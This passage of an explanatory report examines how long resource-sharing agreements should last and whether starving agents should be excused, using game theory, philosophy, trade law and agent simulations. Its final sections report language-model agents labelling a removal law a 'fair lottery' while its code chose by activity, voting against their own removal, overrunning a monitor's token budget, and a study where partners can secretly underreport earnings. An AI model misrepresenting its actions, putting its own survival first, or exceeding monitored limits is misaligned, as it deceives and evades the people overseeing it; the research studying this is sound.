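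Countries can avoid this disadvantage by renegotiating before the treaty expires, with its strict limits staying in force if the talks fail. A country with few windmills must then make concessions to get the looser limit it badly needs, so every country has a reason to build enough windmills beforehand. In the model this leads to the best possible outcome, although the countries would seem to an observer to keep promising deep cuts and then backing out.

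Harstad explains that short treaties can even be worse than none. Countries that expect an agreement soon also expect it to reduce the damage from emissions, so they see less need for their own windmills and may invest less than they would if no agreement were coming. If investment matters enough, the harm from investing less outweighs the benefit of the emission limits. In his model, the best treaty length therefore increases with the severity of the hold-up problem and decreases with uncertainty about the climate.

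All these results assume that countries obey the limits they sign. They are also theoretical, since there have been only two global climate agreements, which Harstad considers too few to learn much from.

### Using the length to attract members

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) showed that the hold-up problem can also give countries a reason to join. In its model, countries first decide whether to take part, and those that join then choose how long the treaty lasts. If a country that was expected to join stays out, the others can either sign a long treaty without it or sign for one period and try again with everyone.

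If one country stays out and the others sign for only one period, they invest little because new talks are near, and the resulting higher emissions hurt the country that stayed out. This can make staying out worse for that country than joining. The threat to sign for only one period is believable only if the other countries would rather wait than sign a long treaty without the country that stayed out.

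Lecture notes by Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, give the conditions for a treaty with more than three members. The remaining members prefer to wait for a missing country if the full membership m satisfies

m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((x + d)/(x + 1)))

and the missing country prefers to join if

m ≤ 3 + 2d/(x − d)

where d is the discount factor and x measures how steeply the cost of green technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy. If x is no greater than d, the missing country always prefers to join. A discount factor of 0.9 gives these maximum sizes:

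| Relative cost of technology, x | Largest possible treaty | Why it can't be larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 countries | The others would not wait for a missing country |
| 0.95 | 39 countries | A country would rather stay out |
| 1 | 21 countries | A country would rather stay out |
| 2 | 4 countries | A country would rather stay out |

When technology is cheap, countries rely on it heavily, so a period of low investment hurts them a lot. A large group would therefore rather sign a long treaty than wait for one more member. When technology is expensive, investment matters less, so the threat of a short treaty gives countries little reason to join.

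If a treaty's length is fixed in advance, at most three countries join, as in Barrett's model. Harstad therefore recommends letting the members choose the length once they know who has joined. Even then, a large treaty is possible but not guaranteed, because treaties with two or three members are also equilibria.

Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) showed that the result depends on how long technology takes to develop. They added a second kind of clean technology with a shorter delay between investment and use. Countries don't underinvest in this kind before new talks, and if it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and large treaties are impossible again. The lake has no hold-up problem either, unless the agents can invest in something like gardens. Without such investments, signing for one round while waiting for a fifth agent puts no extra pressure on that agent to join.

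### How agents in the tower value a long treaty

How long an agreement lasts can also change which of its effects an agent considers. In *Social Motives and Social Contracts in Cooperative Survival Games*, Scott, Dubied and Pitt simulated a tower in which a platform of food stops at each floor on its way down, so agents near the top eat first. From time to time, the program moves every agent to a random floor. Agents can sign treaties that combine a health condition, a food limit and a duration, such as "if health is at least 60, take at most 5 food for 5 days".

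An agent deciding whether to sign estimates the treaty's benefit on its current floor, b_short, from the food it has received there. It estimates the long-term benefit, b_long, from everything it has experienced in the tower. It then combines them as

b_total = (days left / treaty length) × b_short + (1 − days left / treaty length) × b_long

where "days left" is its guess at the time until the next move, based on the average of earlier intervals. With 5 days left and a 20-day treaty, the short-term benefit has a weight of 1/4 and the long-term benefit a weight of 3/4.

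Suppose an agent on a high floor expects to lose 8 units of benefit from a treaty while it stays there but to gain 4 in the long term. For a 20-day treaty, the weights on these are 1/4 and 3/4, so the agent values the treaty at −2 + 3 = 1 and signs. For a 10-day treaty, both weights are 1/2, so it values the treaty at −4 + 2 = −2 and refuses. With the longer treaty, the agent judges the terms more as if it did not know which floor it would be on. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Scott and colleagues describe the whole tower as a repeated version of that choice.

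A treaty's length makes no difference to an agent in critical health, because such agents ignore the long-term benefit. For other agents, the formula gives the long-term benefit a negative weight when a treaty is shorter than the time left on a floor. In most of the experiments, the agents moved every 30 days. With 30 days left, a 5-day treaty gets weights of 6 and −5, so the agent would count a long-term benefit against signing. The paper states no cap that would prevent this.

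Scott and colleagues did not vary how long treaties lasted in their experiments, and they programmed the agents to keep every treaty they signed. The study therefore shows how an agent might take duration into account, but not which duration works best or whether agents would cheat as a treaty neared its end. None of the other shared-resource simulations described so far varied how long a limit lasts. The closest comparison is the 16-round game of Zhu and colleagues, in which agents could commit to several rounds at a time.

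### What should happen when the term runs out

Software for language-model agents already uses fixed terms, mainly to stop a single agent from running up costs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with two agents that asked each other for clarification in a loop that ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. The paper proposes giving each task a start time, a maximum duration and limits on resources such as text processed and outside services called. An active contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. A separate monitor checks the limits between actions and halts the agent when it reaches one.

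The monitor can't interrupt a language model partway through a call, so an agent can exceed its budget before the monitor stops it. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used 56,000 before it was halted. Similarly, a monitor at the lake that checked only after each catch couldn't prevent a catch of 30.

Agent Contracts govern how much an agent may spend on a task, rather than what rival agents owe each other. An agent has to stop when its contract expires, whereas at the lake every agent is free to take as much as it can once the limit expires. The five agents at the lake could instead agree that their permission to fish expires, so that nobody may fish until they sign a new agreement. That would protect the fish, but if the talks overran by a single round, all five agents would starve.

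Keeping the old limit in force until the agents replace it avoids both dangers, but it lets any agent that prefers the old limit block a needed correction. The agents could follow Harstad and set a stricter limit than normal during talks. With a limit of 8 fish each, nobody would starve, a full lake would refill even if the fish multiplied by only 1.8, and all five agents would still have a reason to reach a new agreement.

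## Whether agents struggling to survive should be excused: the arguments

A limit of 8 fish leaves every agent enough to eat, but a badly depleted lake may need a limit below the 7 fish an agent needs to live. After a catch of 30, for instance, the lake needs a limit of 5 for one round to recover from 60 fish to the break-even stock of 70. Suppose four of the five agents have stored fish and can manage on a catch of 5. The fifth, A, has no store and will die if it keeps the agreement.

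### Three kinds of exemption

The group can make an exception for A in three ways. It can lift the limit entirely for an agent in need. It can raise the limit only as far as A needs, here from 5 fish to 7. Or it can leave the limit at 5 and not punish A for exceeding it.

| Rule | A's limit | Is a catch of 7 a breach? | Can the group punish a catch of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit stops applying | None | No | No |
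| The limit is relaxed to A's need | 7 | No | Yes, for the 23 fish above the limit |
| The breach goes unpunished | 5 | Yes | Only if the excuse is restricted to what A needed |

If the limit stops applying and A fills its boat with 30 fish, the next round starts with 20, enough to feed only two agents. If A takes 7 instead, the next round starts with 66, and the other four can raise that to 70 by each catching half a fish less. A critic of Hobbes, quoted in Pomona College's *Hobbes's moral philosophy*, similarly agreed that a starving man may take enough meat for one meal, but not an ox.

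Leaving a breach unpunished differs from relaxing the limit, even if A takes 7 fish either way. If the breach goes unpunished, A has still broken its promise, so it may owe the others 2 fish once it recovers. The breach may also release the others from their promises, if those held only while everyone kept to the limit. A group can also partly excuse an agent, as Blackledge and colleagues did when they gave weak agents shorter bans.

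### Hobbes and Kant on self-preservation

Hobbes wanted a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke a covenant, yet he excused starving people who stole food. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he argues that people give up rights only to gain something good for themselves, so nobody can be understood to have given up the right to save his own life. A promise not to defend oneself against force is therefore void. In chapter 27, he writes that a man who takes food by force or stealth in a great famine is "totally excused" if he cannot get it with money or through charity.

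Hobbes held that a total excuse removes the obligation itself, because anyone who breaks a law that still binds him commits a crime. His rule is therefore an exemption from the limit, but it covers only people who fear bodily harm and see no other way to escape it. A man who kills someone he expects to attack him later, when he has time to ask the ruler for protection, is guilty of a crime. By the same reasoning, an agent may break the limit if it will starve this round, but not if it merely expects a hard season. Need also doesn't cancel every promise made under pressure. Hobbes held that a prisoner who promises a ransom in return for his life must pay it.

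Immanuel Kant discussed a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another man off a plank that can support only one of them. He considered the sailor guilty but exempt from punishment. *Kant and the Supposed Right of Necessity* (2026) examines this argument and Kant's rejection of a right to kill innocent people in an emergency.

Both philosophers thought that threats of punishment fail to deter in such cases. Kant's sailor faces certain death by drowning if he obeys the law, and only a possible death sentence if he breaks it. Hobbes observed that even a man who is sure to be executed later gains some time by saving himself now. On Hobbes's view, A's neighbours have no complaint if it breaks the limit to stay alive, whereas on Kant's, someone who breaks the law to survive may have wronged another person even though no court should punish him.

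### Why threats fail

The folk theorem relies on agents that expect to live long enough to be punished. Suppose an agent survives from each round to the next with probability s, whether or not it keeps its promise. A fish next round is then worth d × s fish now, where d is the discount factor, so keeping the limit of 10 is worth 10/(1 − ds). When survival is certain, permanent exclusion deters a catch of 30 if d is at least 2/3, but here ds must be at least 2/3. Since d can't exceed 1, the threat of exclusion can't deter an agent whose chance of surviving each round is below 2/3, however patient it is. At exactly 2/3, an agent that keeps the limit can expect to live for three rounds, counting the present one, and to catch 30 fish in that time, as many as it would catch in a single breach.

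A short crisis weakens the incentive to keep a promise less than a long one does. If only the next round is dangerous and the agent's discount factor is 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 10 + 90s, where s is the agent's chance of surviving the crisis. This exceeds the 30 from breaking the promise as long as s is above about 22%. The group can also confiscate the extra catch on the shore, which deters even an agent with no chance of surviving, because the agent loses the extra catch immediately.

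Neither remedy helps when keeping the promise would kill the agent. Suppose that obeying the limit is fatal with probability c, and breaking it is fatal with probability p, the chance that the others find out and take everything. An agent that cares only about survival does better to break the limit whenever p is less than c. If obeying means certain death, it should break the limit even when it has a 99% chance of losing everything. A heavier penalty can't change this, because the agent already stands to lose everything.

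The threat of a penalty can still influence how much a starving agent takes. A needs only 7 fish to survive, so a penalty for taking 30 gives it a reason to stop at 7. This favours relaxing the limit over suspending it, because suspending it removes that penalty.

### The desperation threshold

De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, modelled people who are in serious trouble if their resources fall below a "desperation threshold". In each round, an agent can work alone, cooperate or steal. Working alone neither gains nor loses anything, and cooperating gains 0.2 units if nobody in the agent's group steals. Stealing has a two in three chance of gaining 5 units and a one in three chance that a central authority catches the thief and takes 10 units, so it gains nothing on average.

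An agent 3 units below the threshold stays there if it works alone and rises to 2.8 units below if it cooperates. A successful theft takes it 2 units above the threshold, while a failed one leaves it 13 units below. In the model, agents with very low resources should always steal, however trustworthy the others around them are. Raising the punishment from 10 to 15 or 20 hardly changes this. A higher chance of punishment deters them somewhat more, because it makes theft less likely to lift them over the threshold.

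Very harsh punishment can make matters worse. A thief at 13 units below the threshold needs three successful thefts in a row to get back above it. If the punishment is 20, it ends up 23 units below and needs five. De Courson and Nettle simulated populations of 500 agents. In populations close to the boundary between general cooperation and general distrust, punishments of 20 or 25 led to distrust, because agents that failed once became so poor that they had to keep stealing. A very high probability of punishment had the opposite effect in some populations, because it led some of the poorest agents to cooperate.

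The agents in this model meet strangers in every round and have no reputations, unlike five neighbours at a lake. The model also assumes the threshold. Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023), in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, therefore tested how people behave when they face one, using four experiments in which 1,000 British and American adults played a similar game for money. In the third, players lost part of their earnings for every round below 200 points. Being below 200 more than tripled these players' odds of stealing, but made no difference to the odds for players who faced no such loss.

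The experiment didn't clearly confirm the prediction about punishment. It found weak evidence that doubling the fine for a failed theft from 15 to 30 points reduced stealing, and no evidence that the heavier fine worked less well on players who faced the threshold. These players risked a few dollars rather than their lives, so they had more left to lose than a starving agent does.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) asked 472 British and French adults to choose between hypothetical gambles and sure payments. People took fewer risks as they felt less secure about their home, job and basic needs, but beyond a certain point they took more. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used income and unavoidable costs instead of people's own sense of security. A group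 that excuses agents based on measured resources might therefore miss some that feel desperate enough to break the limit.

### An excuse as insurance

Agents may also want an exemption for their own sake before they know who will need it. Suppose the lake is full and the limit is 10. Each round, an agent has a 5% chance of falling ill and needing 14 fish to survive that round. Under a strict limit, an ill agent that keeps its promise dies. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 95% chance of surviving each round, the agreement is worth 10/(1 − 0.855), or about 69 fish, to each agent.

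Now suppose an ill agent may take 14 fish while the other four take 9 each. The total catch is still 50, and an agent that gives up fish in some rounds receives them in others, so its average catch is still 10. An agent no longer dies from keeping its promise, and the agreement is worth about 100 fish. An agent with an alternative worth 80 would refuse the strict agreement but sign the one with the exemption.

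Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without an escape clause. They reason that countries bargain harder over the terms when they expect to be bound for a long time, which can delay an agreement. An escape clause makes the initial terms matter less, because a country can depart from them later when it has to.

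### False, avoidable and simultaneous claims

The insurance works only if the others can tell who is ill. If they can't, every agent gains 4 fish by claiming to be ill. All five then take 14, and the lake is empty by the end of the second round. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge quoted in Pomona College's *Material necessity* (2013), objected to Hobbes's rule for this reason. He thought property would be insecure if other people's needs could override it, because only the person in need can judge how great the need is.

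An agent can also be in real need because of its own choices. It might sell its 3 spare fish every round instead of storing them, knowing that its neighbours will let it take more if it falls ill. Threats no longer work once it is starving, but they might have worked when it was deciding whether to sell. A group could announce that it will never excuse an agent that wasted its savings. But once the agent is dying, the others may prefer to forgive it, and an agent that expects this will keep selling.

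Even honest claims can add up to more fish than the lake can sustain. When two agents are ill, they take 28 of the 50 fish and leave the other three just over 7 each. When three are ill, only 8 fish remain for two healthy agents that need 14. If illnesses are independent, three or more agents fall ill together only about once in 860 rounds. But if bad water makes all five ill at once, they need 70 fish, and the lake can't recover from that catch even if they live on minimum rations afterwards.

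Depletion can endanger every agent at once. If none of the five has any savings when the lake is down to 60 fish, a limit of 5 fish each would kill them all, so they all qualify for an exemption. Allowing them 7 fish each cancels the limit exactly when it is needed to protect the stock, which keeps falling until somebody starves.

A strict limit backed only by threats doesn't save the lake either, but a net that holds only 5 fish stops a starving agent as reliably as a well-fed one. The argument that punishment is useless therefore doesn't settle what to do when an enforcer can make a breach impossible. The group then has to decide whose lives to put at risk. When only A lacks savings, an exemption saves A with little harm to the others. When all five lack savings, exempting everyone eventually causes more than one death, because the longer the group waits to enforce the limit, the fewer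 agents the lake can support. Software can also enforce a limit without making this decision, like the coded contracts in Wyse and colleagues' experiment, which gave zero points to any player unable to deliver.

### A price for using the escape clause

One way to discourage false claims is to make every claimant pay. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two countries have promised to keep trade barriers low. In each period, a country may face unexpected pressure from its own firms to raise them. It has three options: keep its promise, raise barriers and pay a known cost of k, or raise them without paying and lose the other's cooperation permanently. Let B be its gain from raising barriers in that period, and K the highest price it would pay to preserve the agreement. It then follows this plan:

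- If B is less than k, it keeps its promise.
- If B is between k and K, it pays k, raises its barriers for one period and then returns to the agreement.
- If both B and k are greater than K, it leaves the agreement.

If the price of escaping is too low, countries escape all the time and the promise means little. If it is too high, they abandon the agreement when pressure is severe. At a suitable price, a country's choice shows how badly it needs relief, so the others only need to see that it paid and don't have to judge its reasons.

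A starving agent at the lake can't give up fish now, but it can later. Suppose any agent may take 14 fish instead of 10 if it accepts a limit of 8 for the next four rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fish it gives up later are worth 6.2 fish now. A healthy agent that values the 4 extra fish at 4 won't use the clause, but an ill agent that needs them to survive will.

Delayed payment has less effect on agents that may not live to make it. With an 80% chance of surviving each round, an agent's expected repayment falls to 3.8 fish, so it gains by using the clause even when it isn't ill. Rosendorff and Milner found that a suitable payment can preserve cooperation at any discount factor, but that the payment has to be smaller when agents value the future less. In a group with both secure and endangered members, there may therefore be no single payment that suits everyone, because one large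 enough to discourage the secure members from using the clause needlessly could drive the endangered ones out of the agreement.

Trade agreements show some of the same behaviour. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report 92 cases under the corresponding American law between 1975 and 1990, of which 13 led to protection. Countries can also restrict imports by alleging that foreign firms are selling below a fair price, which is usually less burdensome for them. They have done so more than 2,000 times worldwide since 1970. The 92 cases and the 2,000 cover different places and years, so they only loosely support the claim that less burdensome escapes are used more.

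The theory doesn't fit the lake perfectly because trade barriers don't deplete a shared resource. For simplicity, Rosendorff and Milner assume that pressure in one country is independent of pressure in the other, and they say that dropping this assumption wouldn't change their main result. At the lake, five agents that all accepted the penalty in the same round could still destroy the resource.

### A firm limit when nobody can observe need

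Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked what rule is best when only the agent knows its need and no payments between agents are possible. Their example is a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted. When making the rule, the person values consumption now, c, and consumption later, k, at

θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure the benefit of each, and θ is higher when the present need is greater. When the time comes to choose, the person instead values them at

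θU(c) + βW(k)

where β is less than 1, so the future counts for too little. A group that shares a lake has a similar problem, because each agent gives too little weight to the fish it leaves for the others.

The best rule always treats everyone above some level of need alike, because giving more freedom to an agent that claims the highest need has no benefit. Such an agent would take too much whatever its actual need. Under certain conditions on how needs are distributed, the best rule is a cap with free choice below it.

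Suppose the right catch for an agent is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15 fish, but every agent wants 2 more than that. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best cap is 13. Agents that should take less than 11 each take 2 too many. Those that should take between 11 and 15 take 13, which is right for them on average.

This reasoning treats need as a matter of degree and ignores the possibility that the agent dies. An agent that needs 15 fish to survive will break a cap of 13 if only threats enforce the cap. A firm cap therefore works better for agents facing hardship than for agents facing starvation, unless the group can physically prevent larger catches.

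Wasteful requirements can improve on a cap. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original results and showed that the best contract may make an agent destroy some of its resources, even when its need is greatest. At the lake, this might mean letting an agent take extra fish only if it throws part of the catch away or spends hours queuing for permission. Such requirements can discourage agents that don't need the fish, but they also take fish or time from those that do.

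### Checking the largest claims

If the group can check an agent's need by spending resources, it can combine a cap with an exception. An agent chooses freely up to the cap. If it needs much more, it can request an audit, and the group then allows it the amount its need justifies. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, proved that this rule is best when checking takes few enough resources.

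In the previous example, an agent that should take 12 fish wants 14. An audit would give it 12, so it prefers to take 13 without one. Only agents that should take more than 13 gain by asking for an audit, so the group never has to audit everyone. The group can also lower the cap, say to 10, without ruining agents with greater needs. Agents that should take 9 can then no longer take 11 by pretending to need more, since any catch above 10 requires an audit.

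When audits are more expensive, it can be better to check only medium-sized claims and leave the largest unchecked. That arrangement works only if the group commits in advance to decisions it would later want to change. Halac and Yared found that if the group can't commit in this way, it does best to set a cap and audit claims above it, whenever auditing is worthwhile.

Governments use similar rules. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), Halac and Yared describe Germany's limit on public borrowing, which the government may exceed after a natural disaster or in an unusual emergency outside its control. Parliament must approve the exception and a plan to repay the extra debt. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes the rules of GATT and the World Trade Organization, which let governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but require them to show that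 circumstances justify going above it.

At the lake, an audit that takes longer than one round comes too late, but the group could let a claimant eat first and check its store afterwards. Threats do work on a lying agent, because it isn't starving and has a future to lose. If the others check one claim in four and a false claim gains 4 fish, a penalty of more than 16 fish deters it, while a truthful agent loses nothing. This assumes, as Halac and Yared do, that audits are always right. If audits sometimes reject a true claim, the group will punish agents that had no choice. To deny relief to agents that had sold their savings, the group would also have to examine how a claimant became hungry.

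### The plea of necessity

International law has a rule that combines several of these conditions. Under Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that breaks an obligation can plead necessity only if the breach was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state can't use the plea if the obligation rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency.

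A successful plea means that the state did no wrong, but the obligation remains. The state must comply again once the emergency ends, and it may still owe compensation for the damage. The plea therefore falls between suspending the limit and leaving a breach unpunished.

*Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defence for a state that breaks an obligation to a "less imperilled" one. A meets this condition when its neighbours have savings, since its 2 extra fish take only half a fish from each of them. If all five are starving, none can plead necessity against the others, because any fish that saves one comes from another that needs it as much. The plea also fails if A is hungry because it sold its store.

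Deciding whether a party caused its own emergency can be difficult even with lawyers, records and years of hearings. Argentina pleaded necessity to defend measures it took during its financial crisis in the early 2000s. Tribunals that examined the crisis disagreed about whether Argentina's own policies had contributed to it.

### A common reserve

Agents can reduce the need for excuses by saving fish together while the lake is full. If each agent puts 1 of its 3 spare fish into a common store in each of two rounds, the group saves 10. When the lake is down to 60, a catch limit of 5 would kill all the agents without the store, but these 10 fish are exactly enough to keep them alive for one round. Each agent catches 5 fish and receives 2 from the store, and the lake recovers to 70. With another 10 fish in the store, they could repeat this and bring the lake to 90.

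A reserve can also cover individual illness. If five agents each have a 5% risk of falling ill in a round, and each illness requires 4 extra fish, they would draw an average of 1 fish a round from the reserve. Each agent could cover this average by contributing 0.2 fish a round. They would need a larger store to survive a run of bad luck or an illness that struck everyone at once.

De Courson and Nettle's model also supports preventing desperation rather than increasing punishment. They cite the Eastern Cherokee, a Native American group that distributed casino royalties to its members without conditions. Young people in households that received the money committed far fewer minor offences, although the courts and penalties stayed the same.

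A common reserve is another shared resource that the agents have to guard, and they may try to take more than their share of it. It can't help a group that is already starving when it signs the contract, or one whose fish spoil before the next round. But false claims on the reserve do less damage than false claims on a depleted lake. An agent that takes 4 fish from the reserve leaves the group with 4 fewer fish, while the same 4 fish left in the lake would have become 8 by the next round.

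## What simulations show about agreements under survival pressure

Arguments about whether to excuse starving agents depend on how much such agents would take and whether a threat would stop them. Simulations let researchers watch desperate agents without harming anyone. Some of these agents follow fixed rules, while others learn by trial and error or run on language models. Few of the simulations include an agreement that an agent can break.

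### Health and motives in the tower

Scott and colleagues based their tower on the film *The Platform*. The tower holds 100 agents, one per floor, and the platform that carries food down it starts with 100 units. Agents can't save food and can talk only to those directly above and below them. Each run lasts 60 days, with agents moved to new random floors every 30 days, and the researchers averaged 30 runs of each version.

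Eating raises an agent's health by

w × (1 − e^(−food/τ))

where w is the distance from a level called "weak" to full health, and τ sets how quickly extra food loses its effect. The first τ units bring 63% of the largest possible gain, and the next τ units only another 23%. Health also falls every day, and it falls faster the further an agent is above the weak level. Both rules make it wasteful to keep a few agents in perfect health while others go hungry.

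An agent below the weak level is in critical condition, and it dies if it stays critical for a set number of days. Two units of food bring it back to the weak level. If it gets less than it needs, it drops to the lowest level of health, and anything beyond two units that day has no effect. A full platform can therefore rescue 50 critical agents that take 2 units each, but only 5 that take 20 each.

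Four motives determine what an agent does when no treaty binds it:

| Motive | Food it takes | Does it sign treaties? |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | None | No |
| Collectivist | Enough to survive, and only after some days in critical condition | Yes |
| Selfish | Enough to stay healthy | Yes |
| Narcissist | As much as it can | No |

Each collectivist waits a random number of days before eating, so they don't all eat on the same day. In a tower of collectivists, hardly anyone died. Altruists all starved together, and narcissists died in large numbers about every ten days because those on the upper floors left nothing for the rest. Selfish agents did better than narcissists but much worse than collectivists. Average utility never turned negative for the altruists, even though they all starved, so the number of deaths is a better guide to how well a group did.

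In mixed groups whose members couldn't change their motives, treaties made little difference. Agents signed only treaties that required what they would have done anyway.

In later experiments, agents' motives could change. The program scores motives from 0 for a pure altruist to 10 for a pure narcissist, and poor health or a low floor raises the score. A "stubbornness" setting slows the change. If an agent's score is 4 and its circumstances would push it to 9, the score rises to 8 in one step with a stubbornness of 0.2, but only to 5 with a stubbornness of 0.8. The researchers programmed hardship to make agents more selfish, so the experiments can't show that hunger has this effect. They suggest also trying the opposite rule, under which hardship makes agents more altruistic.

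### Two treaties for starving agents

The main comparison began with 40 collectivists, 40 selfish agents, 10 altruists and 10 narcissists, all of whom could change motives. In one version they couldn't communicate. In another they could sign treaties that limited how much they ate but stopped applying once an agent became critical. A third version added a treaty under which a critical agent could take at most 2 units.

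The treaties that lapsed when agents became critical did worse than no communication. By then, many agents had drifted towards narcissism, and with no treaty to restrain them they took far more than the 2 units that could help them. The treaties may even have added to the problem by keeping agents from eating while they were healthy, which could have pushed more of them into critical condition.

The 2-unit treaty did much better. It bound even agents that had since become narcissists, provided they had signed while still collectivist or selfish. A critical agent needs exactly two units to recover, so the experiment compares a rule that suspends the limit for agents in need with one that sets the limit at what they need, and the second worked better.

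Scott and colleagues gave the agents no way to break a treaty, which is the only reason a starving narcissist stopped at 2 units. The study therefore tests a treaty's terms but not its enforcement. It also didn't include a limit below 2 units, which would have shown what happens when a group refuses to excuse anyone. The paper doesn't make clear whether healthy agents in the third version still had to follow the earlier treaty, so a change in their limits might explain part of the improvement.

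The last experiment began with agents that all had the same motive. The paper's text calls them collectivists, but its table lists them as altruists. The text is more plausible, since altruists neither eat nor sign treaties. With treaties that lapsed, many agents died and the population swung between mostly collectivist and mostly selfish. With the 2-unit treaty, the mix of motives was stable and far fewer agents died, judging by the chart of deaths, whose scale is 60 instead of 600. These agents were also more stubborn than those in the mixed groups, so the results aren't directly comparable.

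### Laws that language models write for themselves

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's fishery simulation for language models, five agents write their own laws, whereas the researchers wrote the treaties used in the tower. After each round of fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, move fish between members' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the current situation and returns faulty ones to the agents that proposed them. The agents then vote, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

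By default, an agent that exceeds its catch limit loses the excess, so a strict limit could starve it. To prevent this, the tests include an exemption that rules out any limit that would leave an agent with less than the 7 fish it needs for a round, counting its savings. If a limit later becomes too low, the simulation raises it. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the group therefore had to remove somebody, draw on stored fish or let the lake's stock shrink.

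Rehm ran eight models from four companies five times each in every condition. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Members the group had removed did not count as starved.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

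The improvement in the plentiful lake would be significant by itself (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons (p = 0.21). In the tight lake, all five agents could have survived by saving fish during the good early rounds, but they rarely did, with or without laws. The smallest lake could sustain exactly four agents, so a fifth could live only on fish from savings or the treasury.

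In the smallest lake, starting the common treasury with a reserve of 100 fish raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five members were still there at the end. Most groups still failed, although the reserve could have covered their shortfall. The lake started full and shrank over the first few rounds, after which its sustainable catch was 7 fish per round less than five agents need. The total shortfall over 12 rounds was therefore less than 84 fish. But the agents had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and five of the eight models never succeeded.

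In one of these failures, a group running on Mistral Small 4 passed a relief law to top up members with low savings, but the code didn't deduct the payments from the treasury. The law passed its test because nobody's savings were low at the time. Whenever a member later qualified for help, the simulation cancelled the payment because it would have created fish from nothing.

Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also raised success in the smallest lake to 27.5%, but all eleven successful groups had removed members. One of these groups, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also wrote a means-tested welfare law that paid members the difference between their expected resources and what they needed, as long as the treasury had enough. Such a law feeds hungry members without letting them take more from the lake.

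When one agent could pass laws alone, 15.0% of runs succeeded, which was not a significant improvement. These agents passed every proposed removal law but fewer laws overall than the groups that voted.

### Why groups rarely removed a member

The agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three lakes in the standard version and passed about a quarter of them. They approved 35.4% of catch limits and 23.4% of welfare laws. When the test showed that a law would immediately remove a particular member, they approved it only 1.6% of the time.

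Self-interest explains part of this. In the smallest lake, the agents that such a law would have removed hardly ever voted for it, but those it would have spared seldom did either. One exception was a Claude Sonnet 4.5 group that voted 3 to 2 to remove four of its five members. The law's author was among the four, and three of the four voted yes. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code chose members by how long they had been active. Nobody starved in that run, but only because removal doesn't count as starvation.

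Rehm then showed voters different versions of a law that a group had passed. When the stock fell below a threshold, the law cut each member's catch limit to the amount that member needed to survive and removed any member that couldn't meet that need. It therefore removed the agent that an exemption would protect. Another version kept that agent and set its catch limit at 7 fish.

| What the ballot showed | Approval if the law removes the struggling agent | Approval if it protects that agent |
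|---|---|---|
| An immediate effect on a named agent | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| No effect until a later crisis, and no name | 54.7% | 63.0% |

The voters knew that the delayed law would remove someone, and their written reasons mentioned this in two-thirds of the votes on it. When the ballot named the agent to be removed, approval of the delayed law fell to 32.6%. In a follow-up, an immediate removal without a name won only 15.0% approval, so delaying the removal mattered more than hiding the name. Naming the future victim cut approval by 38.6 percentage points when the victim was the voter itself, but by only 5.5 points when it was another agent.

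Scarcity also made voters less generous. Approval of immediate protection for the struggling agent fell from 72.3% in the plentiful lake to 41.9% in the smallest one. A group that wants an exemption might therefore do better to agree on it while food is plentiful. But agents accept a harsh clause more readily before they know whom it will hurt. If they sign it early and want to abandon it once they know the victim, something must again enforce the agreement.

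In a separate set of votes on a simpler removal law, a short note in the prompt had an even larger effect. When the lake was too small, agents without a note accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about putting their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also promised that the community's survival would reward their sacrifice, so the increase can't be attributed to duty alone. An experiment on starving agents could lead to opposite conclusions depending on one paragraph of its instructions.

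Another note required a documented violation and a prior warning before any removal. It cut approval of removing another agent by 28 points, while a note that the agent would die cut it by 10. The voters may only have been following the rule in the note, which the proposed removal broke. But the result suggests that a group might refuse to expel a member for being hungry and still agree to exclude one that broke a promise.

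### Contracts under the threat of bankruptcy

Agents in GovSim-SelfGovern had little to gain by breaking a limit. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied promises that nobody enforced. In one scenario of their MoralSim simulation, two business partners have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them. A partner that underreports keeps the difference. In half of the runs, agents were also told that they would go bankrupt if their earnings after pooling ever fell below 20.

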